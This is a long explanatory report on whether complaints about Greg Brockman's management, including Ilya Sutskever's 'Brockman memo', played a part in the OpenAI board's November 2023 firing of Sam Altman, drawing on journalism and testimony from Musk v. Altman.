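# Did complaints about Greg Brockman feed the OpenAI board's 2023 case against Sam Altman?

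## What happened to Altman and Brockman in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. The journalist Karen Hao and other reporters have since written that directors had heard complaints about both men's management. Whether the complaints about Brockman contributed to Altman's firing is disputed.

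### The board and its power to fire

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk among its founders. In 2019 it reorganised to raise capital through a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board still governed all of OpenAI. Investors usually have some influence over a company's strategy, through board seats or other governance rights, but OpenAI's investors had none (Fortune, 2023). That included Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's Kylie Robison (2023). The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work, benefits all humanity. They could change the management without shareholders' consent.

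Bylaws dating from January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. WIRED, in an article that AIPressRoom republished, reported that directors could remove any colleague, including the chair, at any time, with or without cause, and that a majority could make such changes without notice.

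A simple majority was also enough to dismiss the chief executive. The evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which came to trial in spring 2026. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor testifying as an expert for Musk, compared OpenAI's old and new rules. OpenAI raised the threshold in October 2025 to two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, Shopifreaks reported in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

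OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC noted in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* that six was unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

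In 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors, five of them outsiders, so the outsiders could carry a vote on their own. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts nine directors at a later point and thinks Altman blundered by letting three allies leave without replacing them. Their departures left three employees and three outsiders on the board. A majority of six is four, so the outsiders needed one employee's vote to remove the other two. Sutskever joined them, and Altman and Brockman could not change the result.

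### Brockman's offices and his reporting line

Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he helped found OpenAI. By 2019 he was OpenAI's chief technology officer and chairman of its board. Mira Murati, who had joined in 2018 and led the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, took over as chief technology officer in 2022. By November 2023 Brockman was president and still chairman, while Murati was not on the board.

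According to Mowshowitz's summary of Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article, Brockman reported to Murati as an employee, and Murati complained that he went around her to Altman whenever the two of them disagreed. This is weaker evidence than a company record would be. In its 17 November announcement, OpenAI described Brockman as "reporting to the CEO", which could refer to a standing arrangement or a new one.

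If Hagey is right, Altman managed Murati, who managed Brockman. But Brockman also chaired the board, which oversaw Altman and could dismiss him.

This arrangement is hard to work with, whatever the merits of the people involved. A manager can give instructions to a colleague who sits on the board, but she needs the chief executive's backing to enforce them, and he has his own reasons to stay on good terms with someone who votes on his job. She can't simply appeal to the board, because both men sit on it. An executive with a grievance about either man had to take it to one of the other directors.

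Sutskever was one such director, and he worked in the same building. He was a co-founder with standing among the researchers, and according to WIRED he was reportedly unhappy about his diminished role and how fast Altman was turning research into products. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Hayden Field, 2026), Murati by some accounts gave him a good deal of material about Altman, including screenshots and records of text messages. Sutskever put his concerns into a 52-page document, the Altman memo, and sent it to the independent directors that autumn. Toner later testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced concerns the directors already held.

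### The five days

Field reported from the trial evidence that the four directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The public heard of it the next day.

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Soon after, Sutskever told Brockman in a separate call that he was off the board. Brockman gave this account in a post on X that night, which O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen also say that Brockman was not in the meeting. A chairman would normally expect to preside when a board dismisses a chief executive, but according to WIRED's description, the bylaws did not require the majority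 to warn him.

The same day, OpenAI (2023) announced very different terms for the two men. Altman was to "depart as CEO and leave the board of directors". After what they called a deliberative review, the directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

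The announcement dealt with Brockman in a single sentence, which said that as "part of this transition" he would step down as chairman and "will remain in his role at the company, reporting to the CEO". The directors gave no reason for this and did not criticize him. They did not say outright that he had also lost his board seat, but their list of the remaining directors omitted him, which agrees with his account of what Sutskever had told him. Murati was now interim CEO. According to Hagey, she was already Brockman's manager, but he no longer sat on the board above her.

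Near the end of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the majority of its board was independent. This was true of the four directors who remained, three of whom were outsiders, but not of the previous six-member board.

The board removed Brockman as chair and from his board seat, but proposed to keep him as president. Within hours he resigned, apparently in solidarity with Altman. He wrote to the staff that he was proud of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier, but that "based on today's news" he was quitting. Axios published the message in *Sam Altman ousted as CEO of ChatGPT parent OpenAI in surprise move* (2023). In a further post, Brockman wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

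OpenAI declined that day to explain what Altman had been less than candid about, which led to speculation. In May 2024, Toner rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors and blamed a pattern of dishonesty, saying Altman had withheld information and left the board out of key decisions, according to Fortune (2024). The specific allegations against Altman that later emerged concerned OpenAI's safety processes, his ownership of its startup fund and the release of products, including ChatGPT.

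The board's position weakened over the weekend. Murati, whom the directors had chosen to hold the company together, worked instead to bring Altman and Brockman back. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and unwilling to tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to it. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. It also issued a statement standing by its decision and again citing Altman's behaviour and his lack of transparency with the board. Murati texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name to something, apparently this statement.

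Nadella had meanwhile offered to take on OpenAI's entire staff at Microsoft, under Altman, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. More than 750 of them signed a letter to the board saying that they might move to a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) says that over 90 per cent of staff revolted, demanding Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. The signatories objected that the directors had "terminated Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman from the board", so they treated the two removals as one grievance, although the directors had announced them on different terms. Murati signed first, and by the early morning of Monday 20 November Sutskever had signed too, although the board could not have passed the decision without his vote.

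After Sutskever switched sides, the independent directors had lost their fourth vote as well as the staff's support. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. His tenure ended on Tuesday 21 November with an agreement for Altman's return. Altman came back as chief executive under a new board. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo remained.

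Brockman returned as president but not as chairman. Bret Taylor, who was new to the board, took that role. The four directors had removed Brockman as chairman on 17 November, and this was one of their few lasting decisions from that day.

Explaining those days in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026, Brockman said that "interpersonal tensions" had built up in 2023 and that the company had not dealt with them early enough. He saw no direct causal link to the sudden success of ChatGPT. He spoke of "we" throughout and named nobody, including himself. In late 2026 he is still OpenAI's president and also oversees its consumer and enterprise products and its infrastructure, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*.

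## What have Hao and other reporters written about the complaints?

Brockman did not name anyone when he spoke of "interpersonal tensions", but reporters have. Karen Hao, Keach Hagey, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker have published long accounts of the firing. In Hagey's and Hao's accounts, most of the specific complaints about Brockman as a manager come from Mira Murati.

### Early reports

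Hao wrote the earliest of these accounts, "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", with Charlie Warzel for The Atlantic within days of the firing. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, which spoke to Hao about the article soon afterwards. In the article, Brockman sides with Altman in a disagreement over strategy. Both men encouraged OpenAI to commercialise its work, while Sutskever grew worried about whether the company was upholding its nonprofit mission. A director who shared Sutskever's worry had a reason to want both men to have less influence, whether or not anyone had complained about how Brockman treated his colleagues.

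In October 2024, days after Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported that she had been dealing with complaints about Brockman's leadership style, as well as lingering resentment over her part in Altman's removal. If so, other people objected to Brockman too. But the article describes the pressures on Murati after the firing, so it can't show what anyone told the directors before it. Her spokesperson said that neither burnout nor management struggles had played any part in her departure.

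### Hagey's account of the route around Murati

Wall Street Journal reporter Hagey published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, in March 2025. The book came out in May. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey based the excerpt on dozens of interviews with insiders. She also used internal emails and board documents for the book, according to the summary of *The Optimist* on Pedro Doria's wiki.

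As Al-Sibai retells the excerpt, the directors' doubts grew after they learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund. Sutskever then made a rare call to Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati described to Toner what she regarded as Altman's toxic way of managing, including her complaint that Brockman went around her to Altman. According to TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a digest of the same excerpt, Murati told the board that Altman's style had caused years of dysfunction.

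Each instance of Brockman going over Murati's head counts against both him and Altman, who could have stopped it and, by her account, didn't. Suppose Murati, as Brockman's manager, turns down a change he wants to make to a product, and he takes the question to Altman. If Altman answers it instead of sending him back to her, her decision holds only when Altman agrees with it. After a few such cases, the engineers have good reason to ignore her and wait for Altman.

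The retellings differ on how active a role Altman played. In TBPN's version, Brockman circumvented Murati's authority, which sounds like Brockman's own initiative. Mowshowitz lists "having Brockman" go around her as an example of Altman's management style, which suggests Altman wanted it.

Murati's criticism also reached Altman. According to Mowshowitz, he then brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Al-Sibai adds that this went on for weeks. This episode has little to do with Brockman, but it was more serious for the directors than the original complaint. Most boards would let the chief executive deal with a president who ignores his manager. But a chief executive who pressures a senior colleague to keep her views from the directors is interfering with their work, and they fired Altman on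 the stated ground that his lack of candour had hindered that work.

Both episodes could have a more innocent explanation. Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI and chaired its board, may have thought it normal to go straight to Altman. A manager whose meetings with a subordinate have become tense may also have good reasons to want a third person present. Neither Mowshowitz nor Al-Sibai includes a reply from Brockman or Altman on these points, so we have only Murati's interpretation.

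Hagey reports in the excerpt that Sutskever sent the independent directors two long PDF documents, one about Altman and the other about Brockman. Mowshowitz and Al-Sibai describe only the material about Altman. Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other toxic behaviour, many of them backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack messages. In one example, according to Mowshowitz, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go through the joint safety board. The head lawyer denied saying so. A director could check that example by asking the lawyer, but a screenshot would rarely settle whether Brockman was undermining his manager, because that is a judgement about a working relationship.

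Al-Sibai's account of the directors' vote on 16 November gives no separate reason for removing Brockman from the board.

### Hao's portrait of Brockman

Hao returned to the subject in May 2025 with her book *Empire of AI* and an Atlantic article adapted from it. By then she had many more sources, and the article draws on interviews with over 90 current and former employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Its best-known quotations are about Altman and do not mention Brockman. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Murati told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

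SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, quotes more of what she wrote about Brockman, with page numbers. On page 346, Hao writes that, for Murati, Brockman "was like a second CEO but a bad one", opinionated and so intense that he drove people to burnout. The wording appears to be Hao's own description of how Murati felt. According to the guide, Hao also reports that Brockman jumped into projects without coordinating with other leaders or staff, resisted oversight, and refused to listen to anyone but Altman, which stressed employees and worsened conflicts inside the company. On page 350, Hao writes that Murati also felt Brockman "enabled" Altman's "dumb ideas".

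These are different charges from the one in Hagey's excerpt. If Brockman exhausted the people around him, that was his fault no matter who ran the company, though Altman could be blamed for tolerating it. In Hagey's account, Altman's indulgence made Brockman hard to manage, whereas in the remark about "dumb ideas", Brockman's support made Altman's judgement worse. Murati could well have believed both.

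SuperSummary gives no reply from Brockman to the complaints. It quotes an interview in which he told Hao that his leadership relied on "cohesion" and on people being physically together, so that they could exchange ideas by chance. The interview comes early in the book, on page 54, and apparently dates from 2019, when Hao spent three days at OpenAI for a magazine profile. It shows how Brockman saw his leadership then and can't be a reply to complaints about 2023. In 2026 he talked at length about the firing on a Farnam Street podcast, covering where he was when the board called, why he quit the same day, and how he and others designed a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house the next morning. Farnam Street's description of the episode doesn't mention any discussion of his management.

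OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao on the book, according to Wikipedia's entry on *Empire of AI*, and Altman has criticised it on social media. Inskeep (2025), who talked to Hao, reported on NPR that Altman gave her no interview for it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Hao therefore had to reconstruct the quarrel largely without the company's help. Readers should allow for that, although OpenAI's refusal to take part weakens any complaint it might make about the result.

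### How the complaints reached the directors, according to Hao

The chapter summaries of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki recount Hao's version of events. In late September 2023, Murati met Toner for coffee in Washington. The conversation was mostly routine, but Murati said Altman was pushing the company to release products so fast that something bad could happen. Sutskever then contacted Toner directly for the first time and hinted that the board needed better information.

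In a later conversation, Murati was blunter. She told Toner that Altman was anxious, became manipulative under pressure, and was likely to produce bad ideas when Brockman backed him. She advised Toner not to let another ally of Altman's onto the board. Later still, she said that she and Brockman now got on badly, and that she had discovered he once tried to push her out while OpenAI was developing GPT-4. This last allegation is serious but indirect. Murati told Toner, Hao learned of it by a route not given in the summary, and the summary's writer relied on Hao.

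In Hao's account, at least one director, Toner, heard the complaints about Brockman in conversation. Sutskever and Murati also gave the independent directors dossiers and screenshots, which the wiki describes as evidence that Altman contradicted himself, skipped processes and habitually left no written record. That description doesn't mention Brockman, but it is a summary, so it is only weak evidence that the dossiers left him out, and Hagey reports that one of Sutskever's documents was about him. Even without that document, Murati's talks with Toner are enough to explain how a director learned of the complaints.

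Toner and Sutskever also discussed what to do. She proposed modest measures, such as clearer performance targets for Altman and more oversight. Sutskever expected Altman to meet any formal target without changing his behaviour. The summary also mentions removing Brockman from the board, which might help but would not solve the main problem. This passage matters more than the colourful descriptions of Brockman's character because it shows board members considering his position before the firing. However, they were considering his board seat, not his job as president, and there could be reasons to remove him from the board that had nothing to do with burnout, such as that his was one of the three votes keeping the independent directors from a majority.

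The wiki's summary of the directors' own grievances does not mention Brockman either. The directors objected to Altman's handling of the startup fund, his failure to tell them that Microsoft had breached a safety procedure, his sidelining of the nonprofit, and his apparent efforts to pressure or remove directors who frustrated him.

A review on Mal Warwick on Books gives Brockman a larger role. It says Sutskever told Hao that Altman and Brockman presided over "a directionless, chaotic, and backstabbing environment". The wiki uses very similar words to describe Sutskever's view of the company in autumn 2023, but does not suggest that he gave Hao an interview. The reviewer may have mistaken a thought that Hao attributes to Sutskever for something he told her, so it would be unwise to quote the phrase as Sutskever's own verdict on Brockman.

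### The New Yorker's investigation

Farrow and Marantz published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" in April 2026. The article is about 16,000 words long, and Altman gave them numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Unlike Hao, they could put allegations to him in person.

They also read memos compiled by people at OpenAI, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a research executive who left in 2020 and co-founded the rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the memos with a phrase from the New Yorker article, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz write that the directors were discussing whether both Altman and Brockman were fit to lead OpenAI.

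That goes further than Murati's complaint in Hagey's excerpt, in which Brockman's conduct is mainly an example of Altman's bad management. It doesn't explain why the directors doubted Brockman. They might have been thinking of Murati's complaints, his part in the push to commercialise, or just his loyalty to Altman. The conclusion that Semafor quotes from the article is about Altman alone. Some directors took the memos as proof that he could not be trusted in a role that "entrusted him with the future of humanity".

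### How independent are the accounts?

Hagey and Hao both report that Murati told Toner about her difficulties with Brockman and linked those difficulties to Altman. They differ on how the two women came to talk. Hagey writes that Sutskever sent Toner to Murati, while Hao writes that Murati met Toner before Sutskever made contact. Both accounts could be true if Hagey left out the coffee in Washington and began with a later call. The order matters because in Hao's version Murati began to raise her worries unprompted, while in Hagey's she was answering a director who already had doubts about Altman.

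The agreement between the two books is weaker evidence than it seems. They rely on similar sources, according to Wikipedia's entry on Hao's book. Mowshowitz presumes from the content and timing of Hagey's excerpt that Murati was a source for it, though he says he knows nothing that isn't public. If Murati or Toner, or people close to them, spoke to both writers, the books repeat the same recollection and don't independently confirm it. It would still count for something that the story stayed much the same and that two experienced reporters believed it.

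Murati was not a neutral party either. She was in open conflict with Brockman, and the directors chose her to replace Altman. But Hao portrays her as having first tried to fix the problems inside the company, and as having given Altman candid feedback that made him turn cold towards her. Within days of the firing, she was also working to bring both men back, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to get rid of them. Her complaints may well have been sincere and accurate. They would be stronger with the wording of a complaint from the time, or with a second named colleague of Brockman's making the same charges. The PDF about Brockman that Hagey mentions could contain both. Sutskever later testified that he had written such a document, the Brockman memo.

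## What do the court records show about the Brockman memo?

Sutskever gave a videotaped deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) for *Musk v. Altman* in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that he had written a memo about Brockman as well as the one about Altman. He said far more about the Altman memo, and readers can easily mistake his answers about one memo for answers about both.

### Two documents

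Sutskever testified that he talked to the three independent directors about Altman before sending them anything. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, then asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. In response, he wrote the 52-page Altman memo, Exhibit 19 in the deposition. On its first page he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman.

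Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He said that if Altman had heard of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, then asked Sutskever whether he had drafted "a similar memo" critical of Brockman and whether he had sent it to the board too. Sutskever said yes to both questions. In that exchange, he did not explain what the two documents had in common or say when he sent the second one, whether a director had requested it, or what he wanted the board to do about Brockman.

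Sutskever probably sent the Brockman memo by disappearing email, as he had the Altman memo. Asked why he had used that method for the Altman memo, he said he worried that "those memos" would leak, using the plural before Molo had mentioned a second one. "The board" presumably again means the independent directors, as Hagey reported, because Brockman was a director and would otherwise have received a copy.

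The length of the Brockman memo is unknown. The New Yorker's figure of "some seventy pages" may cover both memos, but it is a round number and may include other material, so subtracting the Altman memo's 52 pages would be guesswork. Although the Brockman memo was sent in a disappearing email, Sutskever said that his lawyers had a copy. On his lawyer's instructions, he did not say who else might have one.

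### Brockman in the Altman memo

Later in the deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about parts of the Altman memo. Four of the passages she chose mentioned Brockman. The memo may mention him elsewhere, because Eddy was trying to show how little Sutskever had checked and had no reason to look for criticism of her client's president.

The first passage is about Stripe, Brockman's old employer. After describing Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, Sutskever said he understood that Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe as well". When Eddy asked for the basis of this, Sutskever said, "Mira told me." He had not asked Brockman about it, and he offered no evidence beyond Murati's word. Murati had not yet joined OpenAI when Brockman came over from Stripe, so she was probably repeating something she had heard. The allegation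 is unverified and concerns a job that Brockman left years before 2023.

The second concerns Dario Amodei, before he left to co-found Anthropic. It appears in a section on Altman's alleged habit of pitting people against each other, under the words "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever wrote that Altman had not taken a firm position. Eddy asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for what Amodei wanted. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for "not accepting or rejecting Dario's conditions". He did not know the conditions precisely, but he felt overall that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

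The complaint in this passage is about Altman's indecision. The passage is also evidence that Amodei once wanted Brockman dismissed, but it doesn't explain why. Sutskever was on Brockman's side of that quarrel and had his own interest in it, because he was a research leader and Amodei wanted to run all of the research.

The third passage is harder to interpret. It deals with Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, undermined him and Murati, and set Pachocki against him. He then added, "Joint work with Greg and Jakub?" Eddy asked what the lie was, and Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. She did not ask about the joint work. Brockman may have been involved in the episode, or he and Pachocki may simply have been working together at the time.

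The fourth is a screenshot of text messages between Brockman and Altman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he got it, then thought it came from Murati. Neither he nor Eddy described the messages, and Sutskever did not explain how Murati would have gotten them. The screenshot appears a few pages into the part of the memo about Altman's alleged retaliation against Murati for her feedback, so it may have been meant as evidence of the retaliation.

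Of the four, only the remark about Stripe is plainly a criticism of Brockman. None describes how he treated colleagues or dealt with Murati as his manager, which Hagey's and Hao's sources complained about. If Sutskever put those complaints in writing, he more likely did so in the other memo.

### What Sutskever checked

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati. When Eddy asked about the people whose words or actions he had described, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive who was Murati's source for the story about Y Combinator. He also had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or Diane Yoon, who was present at Altman's meetings with Murati. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to certain people, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He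 didn't know whether they had, and he didn't recall discussing it with them.

When asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said it didn't occur to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He did not give the obvious reason for caution, which is that anyone he questioned might have alerted Altman. Asking Brockman about Stripe would have been even riskier. But if secrecy kept Sutskever from checking the claims, the directors needed to check them before relying on the memo.

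By 2025, Sutskever saw the matter differently. When Eddy asked about the disputed safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said he had thought at the time that he knew where Altman stood, but realised in hindsight that he had only second-hand knowledge. He said he had not learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Second-hand knowledge could be very useful, he said, but it was "an invitation for further investigation". He regretted his method but did not withdraw the accusations.

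The same episode shows that a claim Sutskever failed to check could still have good support. In video testimony played at the trial in May 2026, Murati said that she had gone to Kwon herself and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She then made sure that the model went through the safety board. The jury therefore heard this accusation from someone who had spoken to both men, but nobody has corroborated the remark about Stripe in the same way.

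Murati also testified that she stood by her criticisms of Altman, which Field reported she called "completely management related". She had put some of them in writing well before the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she objected to "constant panic" and to pressure to move people and projects around. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. Similar evidence of complaints about Brockman, written by Murati at the time, is missing. The passages Field quotes do not name him, and Murati's defence of what she wrote about Altman does not show that she stood by everything she told Sutskever about Brockman.

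Sutskever's answer about screenshots concerned Exhibit 19, so it doesn't show that the Brockman memo also relied on Murati. He had known Brockman since OpenAI's first days, and Brockman described the two of them as "joined at the hip" until the firing, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He could have filled the memo with things he had seen himself, or he could equally have relied on Murati, who was in open conflict with Brockman. His own observations would be much better evidence than her account, but only the memo's text or an explanation from Sutskever could settle which he used.

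### The fight over the memo

The deposition ended in an argument about the Brockman memo. Molo said that Musk's side had learned of it only that day. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, answered that Musk's side had known of it for some time, from public reporting and one of their own exhibits, and had never asked for it. Neither lawyer questioned whether the memo was real.

During discovery, a stage of American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders such as Sutskever. On Friday 17 October 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI, which Musk's lawyers argued might bias his testimony. The stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to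 WIRED, and Sutskever thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on Brockman, OpenAI's president, which makes his admission that he wrote a memo criticising Brockman more believable.

Hixson did not think it mattered whether Musk's lawyers had heard of the memo before. The public knew only that it was "self-deleting", he wrote, so the lawyers had no reason to expect that a copy still existed. He also thought the memo was relevant, but a document only has to bear on the issues in the case to be relevant, so this is not evidence of whether the criticisms of Brockman were fair.

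Sutskever swore that he wrote the "Brockman memo", and Brockman is its subject. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), a legal news summary of this order, wrongly described it as a memo "by another co-founder, Greg Brockman". The lawyers' label makes this mistake easy, and a reader who made it would think Brockman had secretly written to the board, when he was the one being criticized. Two weeks later, MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) correctly called it a memo about him.

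*OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reports that Musk's lawyers sought to have Sutskever held in contempt because he had limited what he would say in his second deposition and put conditions on sharing the memo. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*, he argued that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of discovery, and he offered to let Musk's lawyers review it under strict confidentiality. On 29 October Hixson refused to start contempt proceedings because his order had set no firm deadline. He gave Sutskever until 5 November to produce the memo and finish his deposition, unless the district court granted a stay.

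Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld Hixson's order by 31 October, agreeing with his analysis and finding that he had not acted contrary to law. She also described the memo as one that "the OpenAI board reviewed before firing Sam Altman in November 2023". That goes further than the testimony of Sutskever, who had said only that he sent it. But she was ruling on whether Sutskever had to hand over a document, and did not need to decide which directors had read the memo or whether it affected their votes.

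### Did the memo come out at the trial?

No published account confirms that Sutskever met the deadline, although he could hardly refuse after Gonzalez Rogers's ruling. Early in 2026, thousands of pages of evidence became public, including parts of the depositions of Sutskever, Murati, Brockman, Toner and McCauley. Heath's (2026) selection of highlights, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, does not include the Brockman memo.

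The memo came up when Brockman testified in May. According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Molo said while questioning him that a memo by Sutskever criticized Brockman as a manager, and that the board removed him shortly after Sutskever prepared it. A lawyer's statement in a question is not evidence, and the blog records no answer from Brockman. But "as a manager" is more specific than anything Molo had put to Sutskever about the memo in October. Molo may have read the memo by May, or he may have been drawing on press reports. The blog does not mention the jury seeing the memo, and its text does not seem to have been published.

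### What the witnesses said about Brockman

Brockman testified that he learned of his removal in an eight-minute call and that nobody told him the reason. He thought the board's actions were "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed". If Gonzalez Rogers's description of the memo is right, the directors had already read a written criticism of him and chose not to raise it, so the lack of an explanation is poor evidence that they had no reason to remove him.

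Toner made the sharpest sworn criticism of Brockman, which concerned his conduct as a director. In the deposition excerpts that Heath published, she described an April 2023 email in which Altman suggested to the board that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that this did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, which was aimed at companies training their own advanced models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing the company.

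Brockman testified that he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least his partial recusal, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. That is a reasonable concern for a company's chairman, although it is closer to the reason Toner attributed to Altman than to the one she remembered from Brockman. He said he had also supported removing Toner but did not specify why. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he too had backed her removal at one point, so this alone did not set Brockman apart from the directors who later voted him out.

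In the excerpts Heath chose, McCauley agreed with a lawyer that six matters had contributed to Altman's firing. Three were about safety reviews of OpenAI's models. The others were the stalled search for a director with expertise in AI safety, the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board, and Altman's alleged claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. None was about Brockman's management, but the lawyer wrote the list and McCauley only said yes to each item.

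Murati, the source of most of the specific complaints in the books, seems to have said nothing about Brockman in the testimony that reporters covered. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she said yes when asked whether Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another. Her complaint that Brockman went around her to Altman would fit the claim that Altman undermined her, but nobody is reported to have asked her about it. Toner's testimony about the firing was also about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

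Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had supported firing Altman because an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". He also criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. WIRED's report of his hour of testimony contains no complaint about how Brockman managed people.

The lawyers' aims explain some of this silence. Lopatto (2026) wrote during McCauley's video testimony that Musk seemed to be just trying to remind the world that Altman was untrustworthy. OpenAI's lawyers had no reason to draw out criticism of Brockman. But Brockman was a defendant, and Musk wanted him out of OpenAI's leadership, so a memo full of damaging, well-supported criticism would have been useful to Molo. Molo may have thought Brockman's wealth and diary more useful in a case about whether OpenAI's leaders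 had enriched themselves. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman within two hours, after their lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal.

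## Did the complaints about Brockman help to bring Altman down?

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* did not have to decide why the board fired Altman, and the press coverage of the trial quotes no director on whether the Brockman memo played a part. The idea that complaints about Brockman contributed to the firing combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that directors received such complaints, that they weighed whether Brockman was fit to lead, and that the complaints were among their reasons for dismissing Altman.

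### What would support each claim

A complaint itself, or a statement from someone who sent or heard one, is enough to show that directors received complaints about Brockman, whether or not the complaints were fair. Sutskever testified under oath that he sent the board a memo critical of Brockman, which is enough to show this. Hagey's and Hao's accounts of Murati's talks with Toner also suggest that directors received complaints.

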